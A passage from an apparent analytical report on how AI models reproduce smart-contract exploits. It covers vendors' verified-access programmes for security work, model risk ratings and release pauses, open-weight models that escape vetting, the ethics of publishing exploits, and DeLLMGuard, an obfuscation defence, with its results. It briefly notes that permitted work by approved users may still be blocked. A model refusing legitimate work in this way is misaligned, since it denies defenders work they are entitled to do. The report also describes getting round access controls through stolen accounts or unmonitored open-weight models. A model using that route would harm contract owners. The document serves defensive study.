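| Examples of permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Exploit development, attack emulation, authorised penetration testing | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
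| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Rebuilding an observed attack could count as incident response, which Defense Access covers, or as exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so the classification matters to volunteers like those who write programs for DeFiHackLabs.

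Approval normally covers an organisation's own code and systems, plus independent bug hunting. A security firm that investigates a theft for a client needs a second approval, which takes about a week. TxRay typically finishes an exploit program within an hour of the first alert, so a firm that wanted to use Claude this way would have to apply well before any attack.

Honest applicants can also be refused. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several grounds for refusal unrelated to an applicant's intentions, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every applicant together with the US government. A competent defender may be limited to the generally available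 models because of the country it operates in.

Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login, and users can no longer connect with API keys, the long-lived codes that programs use in place of a password. Anthropic also stores users' data by default to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

These rules should make misuse harder to carry out and easier to trace. But neither company states in its programme description how much misuse the programme has prevented or how many honest applicants it has turned away. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

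### Ratings and pauses

OpenAI also rates the danger of its models' hacking abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and rated it "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Cyber, reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and turned 948 of them (55%) into working exploits. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 with the same surrounding software. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it is told about, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

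OpenAI released the model despite its "Critical" rating, but with tight restrictions. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI began with a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This training should make the model less likely to attack a system its user never meant to test. It doesn't prevent a user from choosing an illegitimate target, so OpenAI still depends on vetting and monitoring.

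Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. That suggests the company doesn't trust its present filters to prevent misuse of stronger models. A pause is a firmer limit than a model's refusals, because outsiders can't use an unreleased model. But earlier models remain in use, and other developers can still release models as capable as the ones withheld.

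### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls depend on the developer or a partner running the model. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't check who they are, see what they ask or take the model back. The developer may have trained it to refuse certain requests, but can't control how users change their own copies.

For this reason, Huang and colleagues assume that attackers control their own models and tools. Attackers already have suitable open-weight models, which they can use without going through verification. GLM 5.3, for example, built the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported in October. TracExp also worked with DeepSeek-R1, though less well than with GPT-5.

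Restrictions on closed models still give defenders a head start. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap doesn't grow, open-weight models should reach the level of GPT-5.5 around the end of 2026, and the rules OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 in May would then lose much of their value.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it, and some evidence suggests they do. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them. The best argument for restricted access is probably that it lets defenders find and fix such flaws before an open-weight model can find them.

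Open-weight models also help honest people that the verification programmes exclude. A volunteer who can't get Red Team Access can still use their own computer to rebuild an attack, if they can afford to run the model.

### What researchers publish

Gervais and Zhou did not release A1, which writes exploits from a contract's code. The developers of APE and STING, the older systems for copying attacks, did not publish their code either.

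Withholding code makes misuse harder, but it also makes results harder to check. This is one reason the comparison of those two systems with TxRay contains errors.

Some researchers limit what they build as well as what they publish. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could find flaws, but left automatic exploit writing out of their test environment because they judged that it would turn the environment into a reusable tool for producing attacks. Anthropic tested its agents' exploits only in blockchain simulators. This kept other people's money safe during the research, but it doesn't limit what somebody else could do with the same method.

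Su and colleagues chose to publish 33 programs in the DeFiHackLabs archive, each for an attack that had none. They argue that people who respond to an attack need to understand exactly how it worked, and that a proof of concept is the most reliable way to show them. The archive held more than 670 programs at the time of their paper, so the addition was small, but a thief no longer had to write the program for any of those 33 attacks.

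TxRay's dataset goes further by including a self-contained exploit, with instructions for running it, for each of its 196 incidents. Wang and colleagues justify this by citing research uses such as training security models. They address misuse in one sentence, calling automated exploit reproduction "a double-edged sword" that can help both researchers and attackers. They don't explain there why the benefits should outweigh the risks.

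On the morning of the PRXVT theft, the researchers also checked TxRay's findings by hand and posted a summary of the cause on X. The summary appeared at 09:58, 52 minutes after CertiK's alert and 75 minutes before CertiK's own explanation. This gave people responsible for similar contracts more than an hour of extra time to protect them, but it gave potential thieves the same extra time to attack.

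### For and against public exploit collections

The best argument for public collections is that researchers need real attacks to test defences on. Huang and colleagues took their test cases from Anthropic's benchmark of exploited contracts, which was drawn from DeFiHackLabs. Without its volunteers' programs, they would have had to work out the cause of each theft themselves. A collection also lets outsiders check a security firm's explanation of a theft.

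Publishing an exploit program also reveals limited new information, because the attack is already recorded on the ledger. Someone with a system like TracExp has about an even chance of rebuilding the program from that record for a few cents.

However, a finished program is much easier to reuse than a trace. PoCShift, for instance, adapted existing programs to attack 256 other contracts. Past attacks can also help a model find new flaws, as they did in *EvoPoC*.

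TxRay's programs rarely rely on the original attacker's contracts or addresses, which makes them better programs but also more useful to someone who wants to reuse the exploits elsewhere.

The harm from publishing an exploit program depends largely on when it comes out. Years after a theft, most copies of the vulnerable contract have probably lost their money or their users, and publication does little harm. In the first hours, other contracts may still be exposed. A short delay would give researchers time to warn the owners, who may be able to move their money even if they can't change the code. A long delay is harder to justify now that a thief may be able to rebuild the attack in minutes. None of these studies counts thefts that began with a published program, so it's hard to say how large the risk is.

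### Making contract code harder for models to analyse

The last kind of limit applies to the target. Smart contract projects usually publish their source code and link it to the contract's address so that users can check it. An agent can use the same link to find the code and search it for flaws.

Huang and colleagues' system, DeLLMGuard, spreads a contract over several addresses, so that the one users deal with no longer leads straight to the readable code. The source code stays public and the contract behaves as before, but an agent has to work out how the parts fit together before it can analyse them. Separate checks confirm that the protected contract still runs the original code.

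The researchers tested DeLLMGuard on 387 contracts that thieves had exploited, using three models. Each agent had 45 minutes per contract and succeeded if it explained the flaw completely. With DeLLMGuard, the overall success rate fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. When partial explanations also counted, it fell from 42.3% to 13.4%.

Most of the evidence comes from 341 contracts that users call directly. The costs per flaw below are calculated from the paper's totals, which are minimum estimates.

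| Model | Flaws explained, ordinary contracts | Flaws explained, protected contracts | Cost per flaw, ordinary | Cost per flaw, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 109 | 44 | $1.05 | $6.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 12 | $0.44 | $4.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 11 | $2.95 | $15.95 |

An attacker would pay five to nine times as much for each flaw, but even $16 is very little compared with what a vulnerable contract may hold. A real search would cost far more per flaw because most contracts don't have one, and a five- to ninefold increase in that cost could turn a profit into a loss. GPT-5's search in Anthropic's study, for instance, only just broke even.

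GLM 5.2 performed best of the three models on both kinds of contract. It belongs to the same series as GLM 5.3, which is a concern for a defence aimed at attackers who run their own models.

DeLLMGuard did slightly better than hiding the source code altogether. The three models explained 102 flaws between them when they had only the compiled code, compared with 67 under DeLLMGuard. Nearly all of that difference came from GPT-5.5 and Claude, as GLM 5.2 did about equally well in both conditions. Altering the comments in the source code, a simpler measure, made no consistent difference.

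To see whether the defence would still work if attackers knew about it, the researchers told GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 exactly how DeLLMGuard works and repeated the test. GPT-5.5 improved from 12 flaws to 32, still only a third of its result on ordinary contracts. GLM 5.2 fell from 44 to 35, probably by chance, because each model had only one attempt at each contract.

The other 46 contracts were proxies, which pass users' requests on to a second contract that contains the main code. The models did poorly on these even without DeLLMGuard, and the drop with it was too small to be statistically significant. When the two models had information about the defence, they explained 14 flaws in proxies, the same number as without the defence.

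Huang and colleagues accept that future agents may overcome the defence. The defence also has to be in place when a project puts its contract on the blockchain, so it would be hard to apply to the old contracts that security firms say thieves increasingly target.

DeLLMGuard could make the first theft less likely, but it would probably do much less against someone rebuilding an observed attack. After the first theft, the execution trace is available to everyone, and it already shows how the contracts fit together.

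The burden on honest auditors depends on whether they work for the project. The project gives its own auditors the source code and a map of the addresses, so they should lose little time. Independent researchers get neither the map nor any other help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may have to do extra work, but don't measure how much.

That drawback could be significant, because outsiders do much of the work of protecting these contracts, as BlockSec did when it analyzed Balancer's 2023 flaw. DeLLMGuard might also have hidden the two new flaws in Anthropic's study from the agents that found them, but perhaps it would also have hidden one of them from the thief who found it.
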